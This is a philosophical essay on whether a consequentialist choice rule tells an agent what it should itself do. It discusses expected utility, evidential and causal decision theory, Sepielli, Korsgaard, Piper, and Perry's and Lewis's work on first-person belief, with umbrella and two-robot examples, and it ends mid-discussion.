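# Does a consequentialist choice rule apply to the agent's own actions, and what must "self" mean for it to do so?

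## What does a consequentialist choice rule say, and what does it leave open about the chooser?

A consequentialist choice rule ranks the actions open to an agent by their consequences and requires the agent to take the highest-ranked one. One version of the rule is central to decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. Another is central to utilitarian ethics, where the results that count are everyone's happiness and suffering. Much of the literature is about what makes one result better than another. A narrower question is how an agent gets from "this action has the best expected consequences" to "I should do it", since the second statement refers to an "I" that the usual statement of the rule does not describe.

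The standard version is the maximisation of expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds up from acts, outcomes and states, a state being anything outside the chooser's control that affects the result. Let A be the set of options, a one option in it, and o a possible outcome. U(o), the utility of o, is a number for how good that outcome is, and P_a(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent takes a. Then

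EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The rule is to take from A the option with the highest EU, or any one of the highest if several tie.

Suppose a woman is going for a walk and the chance of rain is 0.3. Leaving her umbrella at home is worth 10 to her if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it is worth 8 either way, because she stays dry but has to carry it.

EU(leave) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

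EU(take) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8

So she should take it. She should leave it if the chance of rain is below 0.2, the point at which the two options are equal (10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8). She should also leave it if carrying the umbrella bothers her more, so that taking it is worth only 6, even though she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order (dry and unencumbered, dry and encumbered, wet). The advice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the advice.

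### The evidential and the causal formula

The term P_a(o) hides a disagreement about what it is to suppose that the agent takes an option. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, treats the supposition as a piece of news. The probability is the ordinary conditional one, P(o | a), which equals P(a & o) / P(a):

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Causal decision theory treats the supposition as a change to the world and counts only what the change would bring about. In the version due to Robert Stalnaker, and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the probability attaches to a conditional, "if a were done, o would result", written a > o:

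EU(a) = Σ P(a > o) · U(o)

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, sets the two formulas out in a common notation, and nothing differs between them except the probability term.

The evidential and causal formulas agree in the umbrella case because carrying an umbrella neither affects the weather nor gives the woman any evidence about it. They disagree if we suppose that she takes the umbrella on half of all mornings, on hunches whose source she can't identify, and that it rains on five in ten of the mornings when she takes it and one in ten of the mornings when she leaves it. The overall chance of rain is still 0.3. Under the evidential formula, leaving the umbrella is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking it is worth 8, so she should leave it. The causal formula uses 0.3 as the chance of rain whatever she does, so leaving it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and she should take it.

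Causal theorists regard the evidential advice as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Some defenders of evidential theory, notably Ellery Eells, answer that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has any information her choice could give her. If the woman can notice the hunch before acting on it, her act gives her no further evidence about the rain, and the two formulas give the same advice again. This reply works less well for agents who lack that self-knowledge. The best-known test of the disagreement is Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice.

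The evidential formula also divides by P(a), the probability that the agent will perform the act she is deliberating about. The causal formula does not require this probability, and Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that a deliberating agent should have one.

### Three uses of "consequentialist"

Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the word "consequentialism" in 1958. According to *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit 2024), she applied it to almost any position on which no action is absolutely forbidden. The word has since acquired at least three uses, only two of which concern what anyone should do.

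In ethics, "consequentialism" names a theory of what is right. The act version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would produce a greater balance of good over bad. This is close to the choice rule but need not match it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes and the teenager dies. If rightness depends on actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, however sensible her decision was. Pettit instead ties rightness to rationally expected consequences, arguing that a test of whether an agent was justified should apply to her at the time of choice. A theory like Pettit's can have the same form as the choice rule, but most consequentialists offer their theory as a standard for judging acts and do not ask people to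 calculate with it before each one.

Decision theorists and economists use "consequentialism" for a condition on rational choice that doesn't specify which results are good. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the economist Peter Hammond's remark that modern decision theorists hardly question the hypothesis that "acts are valued by their consequences". Hammond developed this idea into a condition on whole trees of successive choices. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, gives a formulation for games. For any given beliefs about the other players' moves, each of a player's strategies yields a probability distribution over consequences. The player is consequentialist if their ranking of strategies depends only on those distributions.

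How much this condition excludes depends on what counts as a consequence. In Perea's example, you are about to walk out of an argument with a friend, Barbara. You would slam the door if you believed she would have shouted at you had you stayed, and leave quietly otherwise. Your preference violates the condition if consequences include only what people actually do, because it depends on something Barbara never did. If consequences can also include what she would have done, you satisfy it. Perea therefore makes the list of consequences personal to each player. This is reasonable, but it leaves the condition fairly weak, because a player who seems to violate it can often be shown to satisfy it by describing the results in more detail.

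In the third, purely descriptive use, a consequentialist is any system that selects actions by their predicted results. A chess program that searches several moves ahead and plays the move with the best forecast fits this description, and so does a person planning a train journey. The description doesn't imply anything about what either should do. We can use the same mathematics to describe how an agent chooses or to prescribe how it should choose, so the two uses are easy to confuse. Schwarz points out that we can read decision theory as an account of how people choose, as advice on how they ought to choose, or as a definition of what it is to have certain beliefs and desires.

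The expected-utility rule counts as advice. It meets the condition on rational choice, and it becomes a moral theory if we add that the utility function U measures moral value.

### Where the formula needs a chooser

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* gives a typical formal statement of a decision situation. It has five entries: the available acts, the hypotheses about how things depend on the choice, the outcomes, a function for degrees of belief, and a utility function. It has no separate entry for the agent. The beliefs normally belong to whoever is deliberating, but to apply the rest, one has to settle whose options are the available acts, which event in the world counts as taking one of them, and whose ranking determines the utilities.

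For Pettit, the options in A are the possibilities that are "up to the agent". Schwarz tries to make that exact by counting a decision as available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. On this account, an agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about. A hiker who reaches a junction will turn left or right depending on her beliefs and desires, but a person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks about it.

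An agent's options are hard to define. The philosopher David Lewis defined them as the most detailed propositions the agent can make true at will. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, objects that someone who can raise her hand can also make true the proposition "she raises her hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon". That proposition is more detailed than "she raises her hand", so by Lewis's definition raising her hand is not one of her options.

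The options in A also depend on what kind of agent is choosing. Pettit considers a person who must accept or decline a book for review and who has a poor record of finishing reviews. If the agent is the person over several months, her options include accepting the book and writing the review, which may be the best of them. If the agent is the person at this moment, she can only accept or decline, and declining may be better. If she is acting in the name of a group, the relevant options are the group's.

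Once the options are listed, we still have to say which event realises each one. Someone who eats a blueberry from a bush on a Sunday has also eaten a berry, and has eaten something on a Sunday. Schwarz treats these as a single act under several descriptions, but the descriptions are not interchangeable in the formula. If the eater suspects that the berry may be a poisonous tutsan berry, "eat a blueberry" is the wrong entry, because the probability of poisoning given that she eats a *blueberry* is close to zero, and the sum would then leave out the danger. The description "eat a berry from this bush" includes it.

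Similar reasoning can move the event from the world into the mind. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, describes a doctor, Jill, who means to give a patient drug A without knowing that someone has put another drug in its packaging. She cannot give drug A, so it cannot be true that she ought to. She might also be unable to give whatever is in the packet, because the packet could be empty or she could have a seizure before opening it. Schwarz concludes that the options, strictly speaking, are acts of trying or willing, which no such accident can block. *Options must be external* instead treats options as complete combinations of elementary movements. *Causal decision theories* describes the causal rule as varying only the agent's "physical act" and holding the world fixed up to that moment. These proposals place the choice at different points between deliberation and result, and its placement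 can affect what counts as a consequence of the action and what counts as its cause.

The event, whichever it is, has to be the deliberating agent's own. The encyclopedia entry on causal decision theory therefore represents an act in deliberation with a first-person proposition, which refers to the agent directly and not through a name or description. Besides everything that happens to everybody, a complete specification of the possibilities has to include which individual is the agent, and where and when the decision arises.

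Most decision theorists take the values in the formula, U, to measure the agent's own preferences, though John Broome reads U as a measure of what is objectively better. An agent's preferences need not be selfish. A parent, for example, may prefer dying to letting a child die. So whose ranking the formula uses is a separate question from whose good that ranking favours.

In the umbrella example, the right choice can depend on whose comfort is used to rank the outcomes. Suppose the woman's brother is about to take the same walk, with the same tastes, and the household has only one umbrella. If she takes it, she can expect 8 and he can expect 7. If she leaves it for him, she can expect 7 and he can expect 8. She should take it if she ranks the outcomes by her own comfort and leave it if she ranks them by his, but if she ranks them by the sum, the options tie at 15.

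A ranking by the sum is agent-neutral, meaning that it is the same whoever is acting. If the brother and sister each rank by their own comfort, the ranking is agent-relative. It can differ with the agent who does the ranking, so the two can disagree about which outcome is better without either being mistaken. Pettit reserves the word "consequentialism" for theories with a neutral ranking, which excludes goods such as "my welfare" and even "overall welfare now". Other philosophers apply the word to both kinds of theory. The formula works with either kind of ranking.

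On an ordinary morning with one walker, the same woman fills every blank in the rule, so it makes little difference what "she" refers to. But "she" could refer to at least six things, and they may not always be the same.

- The thinker is whoever has the thought "I should take the umbrella", as opposed to whoever fits a name or description.
- The controller is whoever settles, by deciding, whether the umbrella goes on the walk.
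- The author is the one whose deed it was, and who answers for it afterwards.
- The person who lasts through time is the one who packs in the morning and is still there to get wet in the afternoon.
- The decision procedure is the method or computation that produces the choice, and it could be at work in more than one place.
- The beneficiary is the one whose good the utilities measure.

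## If an action would have the best consequences, does it follow that I should do it?

The reasoning that takes an agent from a ranking of consequences to a decision is short enough to set out in numbered lines:

1. How good it is for something to occur depends only on its consequences.
2. An action is something that occurs.
3. So, of the actions open to me, the one with the best consequences is the best one to occur.
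4. So I should do it.

Line 3 follows from the two premises, but line 4 needs a further premise, because none of the first three lines is about what anyone should do. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli defends a version of this reasoning. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects the view of action that makes it seem natural.

### The two premises

Sepielli (2018), in *Consequentialism and the Evaluation of Action qua Action*, takes the first premise to be obvious. It would be bad if a gamma-ray burst hit the Earth and good if his cold went away, in each case because of the consequences. He counts whatever is part of a thing's own occurrence among its consequences, so the misery of having a cold counts against the cold. This makes the premise easier to accept but also weakens it, much as a broad list of consequences weakened Perea's condition on players in games.

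The premise still excludes some views, including attempts to build prohibitions on killing into the ranking itself by letting each agent rank her own killings as especially bad. Sepielli replies that, other things being equal, it is strange to prefer a world with six killings to one with five.

In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee instead questions whether consequentialism is plausible beyond actions, since some consequentialists apply it directly to motives, institutions and even climates and eye colours. Sepielli, by contrast, finds consequentialism obvious as an account of which events are good, but open to reasonable dispute as an account of which actions are right. The two positions may be compatible, since a theory of the *right* climate is stranger than a view about whether it is good that the climate is mild.

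Nobody in this debate denies the second premise, that actions occur. The dispute is about how much we leave out when we evaluate an action simply as something that occurs. In Sepielli's example, 100 people are about to die in a drought when a flood saves them all but kills 50 others. It seems good, overall, that the flood happened. A consequentialist then argues that an action that killed 50 and saved 100 would be right for the same reason. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they do the most good, answers that whether it is good that an action occurs is a different question from whether it is a good action.

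According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "good" and "better" bear directly only on what we should want or prefer, while "right" and "ought" also bear on what we should do and on whom we should praise or blame. On this understanding, line 3 gives the agent a reason to hope that the action occurs. A bystander who ranks the outcomes in the same way has the same reason to hope, even if the bystander can do nothing.

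### Sepielli on which standard has more authority

Sepielli accepts that the flood example involves two standards. He argues that the standard for events overrides the standard for actions when they conflict.

Sepielli compares "ought" to a standard that nobody should take too seriously, such as what makes the best football play. A quarterback's judgement that "Red 84" is the best play can be enough to make him call it. But if he knows that, all things considered, he ought to call something else, and he still calls Red 84 because it is the best play, he is making a fetish of football. Sepielli thinks the goodness of events has more authority than "ought", just as what the quarterback ought to do has more authority than what would be the best play.

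To show this, Sepielli needs an account of authority that doesn't assume the answer. Derek Parfit distinguished standards that always give us a reason to meet them from standards that merely involve rules, such as those of football and the law. Sepielli finds this uninformative, because the standard of practical reasons implies that we have reasons just as the standard of legality implies legality. We might instead call one standard more authoritative than another if it generally moves us when the two conflict, but then people couldn't be mistaken about which standard has authority. Sepielli accepts a version that refers to what would move a *rational* agent, but he can't rest his case on it, because his opponents would deny that a rational agent would be moved by the goodness of events.

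He proposes that a standard has more authority the less its concept restricts what can count towards meeting it. People who understand "best football play" can argue for Red 84 because it is more likely to score, or for Green 29 because it will take more time off the clock. They can't argue for a play on the grounds that it is beautiful, that someone's wife has bet on it or that it would contribute to world peace, because the concept settles in advance that winning matters and these other things don't.

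"What I ought to do, all things considered" allows many more considerations, but Sepielli thinks it is still restricted because it evaluates an action *as an action*. He compares this to evaluating a belief as a belief, where truth and evidence count but the happiness the belief brings does not, even though that happiness can make it good that someone holds the belief. "It would be good if this happened" has no such restriction, so on Sepielli's account it has the most authority.

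The proposal ranks morality above justice and "ought" above football, as expected in these familiar cases. It also offers an explanation of why the wider standard takes priority. A player who wonders "Yes, it's the best play, but what should I do?" has stopped taking the aim of winning for granted, so the narrower standard no longer has authority for her. Sepielli adds that our conduct should respond to the world itself, including people's pleasures, pains and wills, and that a restrictive concept makes this harder.

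The explanation is less convincing when applied to "good" and "ought". Asking whether something is also the best football play rarely makes anyone doubt what she ought to do. Asking "It would be good if it happened, but should I do it?" can easily raise doubts in someone who was about to kill the 50. If authority worked as Sepielli proposes, this question should raise no more doubt than the one about football, but for many people it clearly does.

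He also considers whether a concept this thin could have correct and incorrect applications. He answers that only ethical argument can settle what is good, and that theories about the meaning of "good" or the nature of action have no bearing on it.

Another objection is that a standard that applies to earthquakes and sneezes can't guide action. Sepielli replies that we don't always need to evaluate actions in order to act. When a waiter asks "Soup or salad?", a diner who judges the soup to be better can say "Soup, please!" without first comparing the acts of saying "soup" and saying "salad". She can choose the soup even if she controls her words and not the soup's arrival. If that lack of control ruled out the choice, we could choose only among movements such as rotating a hand while squeezing a doorknob, yet people do decide to open doors.

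Sepielli concedes that this doesn't cover every case. In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man into the path of a trolley, and the thought that five deaths are worse than one doesn't by itself move an ordinary person to push him. Here we may have to evaluate the actions themselves, but Sepielli argues that we can still evaluate them *as events*, because what we evaluate doesn't determine the standard we use. He borrows Elijah Millgram's name for agency, "Intendo", the game we play whenever we act. We can't stop playing it, but we don't have to judge our moves by its standards, just as Sepielli often cared more about exploring the world of *Super Mario Brothers 2* than about winning.

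These replies make it plausible that a judgement about events can move someone to act. But the soup example depends on its setting, because the waiter has asked *this* diner and her answer decides what she gets. Someone at the next table can agree that the soup is better without having an order to place.

Sepielli doesn't derive line 4 if "should" has its ordinary practical meaning. He allows that the action with the best consequences might not be the one I ought to do, but thinks it would be rational for me to do it anyway. He adds the premise that a rational agent follows the standard with the most authority. But this premise is about how agents guide their conduct, and doesn't apply to events such as floods. So he seems to need a standard for agents at the point where the ranking of events is supposed to replace one.

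### Korsgaard on action as self-constitution

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard traces the appeal of consequentialism to the idea that action is a kind of production. *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism* (Cummiskey, 2011) explains that she finds this idea in John Stuart Mill, and that she grants it leads naturally to judging actions by their results. If the whole point of acting is to produce good, a rule against some ways of producing it seems mysterious.

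Hurley (2017), in *Consequentialism and the Standard Story of Action*, argues that philosophy's usual account of action is not neutral between ethical theories, because its commitments together imply that every reason for action is a reason to bring about some state of affairs. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, attributes the appeal of consequentialism to an outcome-based view of action that removes the distinction between killing and letting die.

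In reply to Korsgaard, Sepielli claims only that whether it is good for something to occur depends mostly on what it produces, and that this is as true of actions as of everything else. He doesn't think action *is* production, and has no view about what action is. His reply is a fair defence of line 3, but Korsgaard's account also casts doubt on the step to line 4.

For Korsgaard, an action consists of an act together with the purpose for which someone does it. Setting the table is an act, and setting it so that it is ready before the guests arrive is an action. Suppose the woman with the household's only umbrella leaves it for her brother, either to keep him dry or to have a favour to call in later. If he stays dry either way and she never calls in the favour, the consequences are much the same, and if we rank events, we may rank the two cases equally. For Korsgaard they are different actions,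 and to justify either one we have to ask whether doing that act for that purpose makes sense as a reason.

She also holds that people make themselves into agents by acting, and that a movement is my action only if I produce it as a whole person, not if a single strong desire takes over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* illustrates this with a colony of tiny aliens who together impersonate a man called Melvin. One alien whispers "Off to the left!", and enough of the others follow to tilt Melvin left. Another whispers "Off to the right!", and he teeters back. So far it is unclear whether the colony has done anything, or whether one alien and then another has got its way. To act as one, the aliens need a general principle for coordinating their movements.

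Korsgaard thinks a person's desires are in a similar position. If I act on an impulse and think this implies nothing about other occasions, nothing distinguishes *me* from the impulse. To be the one who acts, I have to identify with a principle I take to apply, at least provisionally, in other cases. From this she argues for Kant's categorical imperative, which requires us to act only on principles we could will as universal laws.

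On this view, a ranking of events compares things that might happen. It bears on what I should do only through a principle that I act on as a whole person. The "should" comes from what acting is. A chair that nobody can sit on is defective, and it makes little sense to ask why chairs should be fit to sit on. Korsgaard thinks a would-be action that fails the standards of action is defective in the same way.

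Someone who drifts through life might object that they don't have to be an agent in this demanding sense, so the standards for agents don't apply to them. Korsgaard replies that no standard could correct us if we could escape it by declaring ourselves a different kind of thing, and that acting is our "plight", since there are things we have to get done. The encyclopedia questions whether getting things done takes so much unity. A government may have to direct most activity itself in an all-out war, but in peacetime it can let firms compete within a framework of rules. Perhaps a person could also get by with looser organisation, in which not everything she does is attributable to her as a whole.

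Cummiskey grants Korsgaard's entire account of agency and asks why the principle that unifies a person couldn't be consequentialist. Korsgaard says that maximising any overall good is a substantive aim, whereas the principles that constitute action are purely formal. Cummiskey answers that such an aim could still emerge from the formal tests. Kant himself thought that reason requires us to adopt our own perfection and the happiness of others as ends. A principle of doing the most good also doesn't defeat itself when everybody adopts it, since universal adoption would further promote the good.

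Korsgaard also argues that utility can't be my most basic principle, because I would have to tell myself the truth about whether the truth is useful. Cummiskey points out that I would also have to know the truth about whether a principle passes Kant's tests, so the problem may be general. He adds that her two formal principles don't seem to guarantee a unified self. The requirement to take the means to my ends doesn't determine how to fit those ends together, and the categorical imperative only excludes some of them.

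Cummiskey's main reply seems right. If Korsgaard's account of agency is correct, the fact that an action would have the best consequences does not automatically mean that an agent should do it. She can still reach that conclusion by adopting "do what has the best consequences" as her own principle, provided that the principle passes the formal tests.

### Piper and the Humean self

Adrian Piper, who also draws on Kant, traces the problem to a theory of the self. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she claims that all "so-called consequentialist theories" presuppose what she calls the Humean conception of the self, after David Hume. In the chapter *A Refutation of Anscombe's Thesis*, she specifies that they depend on it for their models of motivation and rationality. She writes "so-called" because she thinks we can classify any plausible moral theory as consequentialist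 or deontological more or less at will.

Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, describes the Humean self as structured and motivated by its desires. It uses reason to rank those desires, make them consistent and find efficient ways to satisfy them. It looks to the future because it expresses itself by bringing about states of affairs it doesn't yet have. On this view, I can desire the common good even at some sacrifice to myself, but unless I do desire it, believing that an action would serve it won't move me to act.

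This conception fits expected utility closely if U measures what the agent wants. P then represents her beliefs about how to get it, and the only role left for reason is to maximise. It also offers a premise for reaching line 4: I should do the action because it is the best means to my ends. Piper (1986), in *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification*, examines the corresponding strategy for justifying a moral theory, which is to show that what the theory prescribes is the best means to an agent's final ends, whatever they are.

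Piper argues that an agent with a Humean self can't say why her ends deserve this deference. She can judge a desire by a second-order desire about what kind of person to be, but then we can ask for a reason to trust that desire, and so on without end. Harry Frankfurt proposed that the agent stops the regress by committing herself decisively to some desire. Piper replies that without further grounds the commitment is arbitrary, since someone's deepest desire might be to spend every evening howling at the moon. Piper proposes instead a self structured and moved by internalised norms, with a highest norm of theoretical rationality that holds it together. She thinks such norms, along with habit and upbringing, already explain much of what we do, such as saying "Hello?" when we answer the telephone, without much help from desire.

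Piper's thesis looks too strong as a claim about *all* consequentialist theories. Sepielli says he can make the distinctions he needs without talking about desires. Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialist would act on an end that reason requires, whatever she happened to want. Piper herself treats a moral theory's account of what is valuable as independent of its principles for guiding deliberation. Lines 1 to 3 belong to the account of value, which doesn't need a theory of motivation. Line 4 is meant to guide a deliberating agent, so it needs some view of what can move her. Decision theory most readily suggests the Humean conception, but there are rival conceptions.

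### From describing a chooser to advising it

A different argument for line 4 starts from a fact about the chooser. The chess program plays whichever move has the best forecast. If that move is to sacrifice its queen, it follows that the program will do so, but not that it *should*. If it plays something else, either the description of the program was wrong or the program has malfunctioned. By contrast, when a person ignores good advice, the advice is still good and the person has made a mistake.

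To get from "this system selects actions by their consequences" to "it should", we need a standard that the system could fail to meet and a reason to apply that standard to it. One candidate is the system's purpose. If people built a chess program to win, it should make a winning sacrifice in the sense that a chair should be fit to sit on. This "should" is limited, like the "should" in saying that a football team should run the best play. In the same sense, a device built to pick the most effective poison should pick that poison.

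The instrumentalist relies on the system's ends instead. Candace Vogler's work, which the encyclopedia discusses, ties reasons for acting to steps towards an end. By this test, someone who obsessively keeps chopping nuts after finishing a salad is irrational. But the test doesn't rule out bad ends, and Vogler accepts that a person can be vicious without being irrational.

Korsgaard thinks even the instrumental "should" needs a foundation. *How We Can Be Free* (2025), her paper on Kant's attempts to justify the moral law, derives both the requirement to take the means to one's ends and the categorical imperative from the nature of action. Korsgaard also notes in *The Activity of Reason* that we call a person rational either when her beliefs and actions conform to certain principles or when she consciously guides her deliberation by them. A description of a system's choices could show that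 they conform to certain principles without showing that the system guides itself by any principle.

Her approach also has difficulty with the gap between describing and advising. If a movement must meet the standard to count as an action, then a movement that fails to meet it seems not to be an action, and nobody could act badly. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, responds by distinguishing constitutive rules, which make an activity what it is, from regulative rules, which govern an activity that people could carry on without them. She argues that, given this distinction, an autonomous agent can violate the categorical imperative.

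A much older source for the "should" is a lawgiver. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Rationalism* attributes to Anscombe the view that consequentialism has the form of a divine law, but its content assumes there is no divine legislator. If that is right, consequentialists who speak of what we ought to do are relying on an authority that their own theory assumes does not exist.

### What the step requires of the self

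Sepielli describes action as "the only channel for influencing the world that we can control", so for his premise the "I" of line 4 only has to be the controller, the one whose decision settles whether the event occurs. The instrumentalist also requires the ends to be the agent's own, although the agent need not benefit. Korsgaard requires the agent to be an author who acts as a whole, and she draws on the same need for unity in replying to Parfit's doubts about personal identity over time.

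These requirements differ in the case of the woman who takes her umbrella on hunches she can't explain. Suppose that taking it would in fact have the best consequences. If it is up to her whether she takes it, she has the kind of self Sepielli's account requires. For the instrumentalist, she should take it only if that serves something she wants, such as staying dry. On Korsgaard's account, if she has no principle about when to act on a hunch and the hunch simply causes her to take the umbrella, she has not fully acted.

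## Does the agent need to think of the action as its own?

We can state the ranking in line 3 without the word "I": of the actions open to agent C, pressing a certain button has the best consequences. If C believes this but doesn't realise that she is C, she may do nothing, or try to find C and tell her. Line 4 uses the word "I" to close the gap between C's belief and her action. Philosophers disagree about whether closing this gap always requires a thought about oneself as oneself (a first-person or *de se* thought), or whether it is enough for the verdict to be suitably connected to the body that will carry it out.

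### Perry and the trail of sugar

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. He kept pushing his cart around a tall counter, and the trail got thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

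Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a name loses the explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", and "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well if he believed he was de Gaulle. Descriptions have the same problem. Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but he would still have to believe that *he* was that philosopher.

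Perry could even point at the right man and still continue the chase. Suppose there had been mirrors at the ends of the counter, and he had mistaken his own reflection for a shopper in the other aisle. If he had pointed at it and said, "He is making a mess," he would have been right, but he would have sped up to catch the other shopper.

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and when or where. "Now" is another, and Perry thinks it can be just as hard to replace. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting and has believed all morning that it starts at noon, but he sits in his office until he thinks "it starts *now*". Similarly, an agent who knows that the best time to press the button is noon also needs to think "the best time is *now*".

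Perry's solution is to distinguish what someone believes from the state she is in when she believes it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to look in their own carts, but each believes something about a different person. Similarly, C and a bystander can both believe that it would be best for C to press the button. But only C can believe it by being in the state she would express as "I should press it", the state that normally leads to pressing.

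### Lewis's two gods

Perry didn't know whose sack was leaking, but an agent might know every fact about its world and still not know which individual it is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods in this position. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Suppose that things would go best if the god on the tallest mountain rested tomorrow while the other carried on. Both gods know this, but neither knows whether to rest.

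Lewis argues that even if we told the gods which possible world is real, neither would know which of its two mountains he lives on. This answers the objection that the gods are missing a fact after all, because there may be another possible world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have changed places, and they don't know which of the two is real.

Lewis concludes that the god knows what the world is like but has yet to ascribe a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. He extends this account to all beliefs. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to herself the property of living in a world where it does.

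According to Lewis, decision theory hardly has to change. The usual version assigns probabilities and utilities to ways the whole world might be. Lewis assigns them to centred worlds, each of which is a possible world together with an individual in it who might be the agent. This formally meets the requirement that the possibilities specify which individual is choosing.

He illustrates it with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac from an earlier paper by Perry. Lingens is lost either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up. He has worked out that there is a lost amnesiac in each library and that he is one of them. Each amnesiac can go up or down, which makes four possible combinations, but Lingens has eight possibilities to consider because he could be either man in each. If both men go down, one gets out and the other doesn't, and Lingens needs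 to know which of them he would be. If getting out is worth 1, staying lost is worth 0, and x is his probability of being the man at Stanford, then going down is worth x and going up is worth 1 − x. Lingens could know everything that happens in both libraries and still have no value for x.

### Two robots with one plan

Lingens wants something for himself, namely to get out. First-person belief also matters to agents whose goals are entirely impersonal. Suppose there are two identical robots, one in room L and one in room R, each with a button. Both want the highest joint score, and both know how the scoring works:

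| | R presses | R waits |
|---|---|---|
| **L presses** | 4 | 10 |
| **L waits** | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is for the robot in L to press and the robot in R to wait. If each robot knows which room it is in, they score 10.

If neither knows its room, an instruction that works only by room number is no use to them. We can tell both to press, which scores 4, or tell both to press with some probability p, each using its own random device. The chance that only L presses is p(1 − p), and the chance that both press is p². So the expected score is

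10p(1 − p) + 4p² = 10p − 6p²

This is highest when 10 − 12p = 0, which gives p = 5/6 and a score of 25/6, or about 4.17. Randomising therefore gains them very little over always pressing, and they still lose more than half of what the plan offers. (If they shared one random device, they would always do the same thing and could not beat 4.)

We can also do the calculation from the position of one robot, which thinks it equally likely to be in either room. Let q be the probability that the other robot presses. If this robot presses, it expects 4q + 10(1 − q) on the supposition that it is in L, and 4q on the supposition that it is in R. If it waits, it expects 0 in L and 10q in R. Averaging over the two rooms gives

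EU(press) = ½(10 − 6q) + ½(4q) = 5 − q

EU(wait) = ½(0) + ½(10q) = 5q

These are equal when q = 5/6, so if the other robot follows the best shared instruction, this one has no reason to depart from it. The halves in the formula are the robot's probabilities for *its own* location, and they can't come from the plan, which both robots know in full. The absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two identical junctions he has reached, has a related problem.

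The scores don't depend on which robot is "me". Some philosophers include first-person elements in the outcomes, so that "I pressed" can be worse than "someone pressed", but the robots need to find their places in the plan even without that preference.

### Cappelen and Dever's objection

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires any special first-person thought. They argue that Perry's cases are examples of something more general. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think Perry showed only that an explanation of action may no longer be true if we replace "I" with another expression for the same person. The same can happen with expressions for other people. Lewis mentions a man who trusts the Lord High Auditor but not the Paymaster-General, unaware that they are the same person. His trust in the Auditor might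 explain why he hands over some money, but we couldn't substitute "Paymaster-General" for "Auditor" in that explanation.

In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant. In 1979 he called an indexical essential if replacing it destroys the explanation of an action or forces us to add assumptions. An indexical can be essential in this sense in the supermarket case even if not every possible action requires one, and Cappelen and Dever's main target is the claim that every possible action does.

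In *Action without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) discuss François, who ducks under a table just before a gunman fires at him. The usual explanation cites beliefs and desires that he would express with "I". Cappelen and Dever propose to leave these out and say that François ducks because he believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks.

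François's friend Anaïs might have all the same beliefs and desires as he does, but run for help instead of ducking. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference by what each of them can do. On their account, every agent has an "action inventory" of the actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action when the agent notices that it matches something in the inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anaïs's, so that intention doesn't lead her to act. Cappelen and Dever claim only that action *could* work this way, not that it does in people. One possible agent of this kind is enough to refute the claim that all action requires first-person thought.

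The robot example shows what this model assumes. Each robot could intend that the robot in L press. If "the robot in L presses" is in only one robot's inventory, the correct robot will press and they will score 10, even though neither has a belief about where *it* is. But the robots are identical, and all each can do at will is press its own button. Something has to connect a robot with its room for the intention to match that ability. Cappelen and Dever are right that this needn't be a first-person belief, but the inventory now provides the connection that such a belief would have provided.

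### Bermúdez, Babb and others in reply

In *Understanding 'I'*, their review of a 2017 book by José Luis Bermúdez, Cappelen and Dever say that he set out to give the real argument behind Perry's and Lewis's cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* gives a simplified version of the argument. An explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have all the beliefs and desires it cites and still not act. François could have all the beliefs and desires cited in the impersonal explanation and still not duck if he believed that he wasn't François, so that explanation is incomplete.

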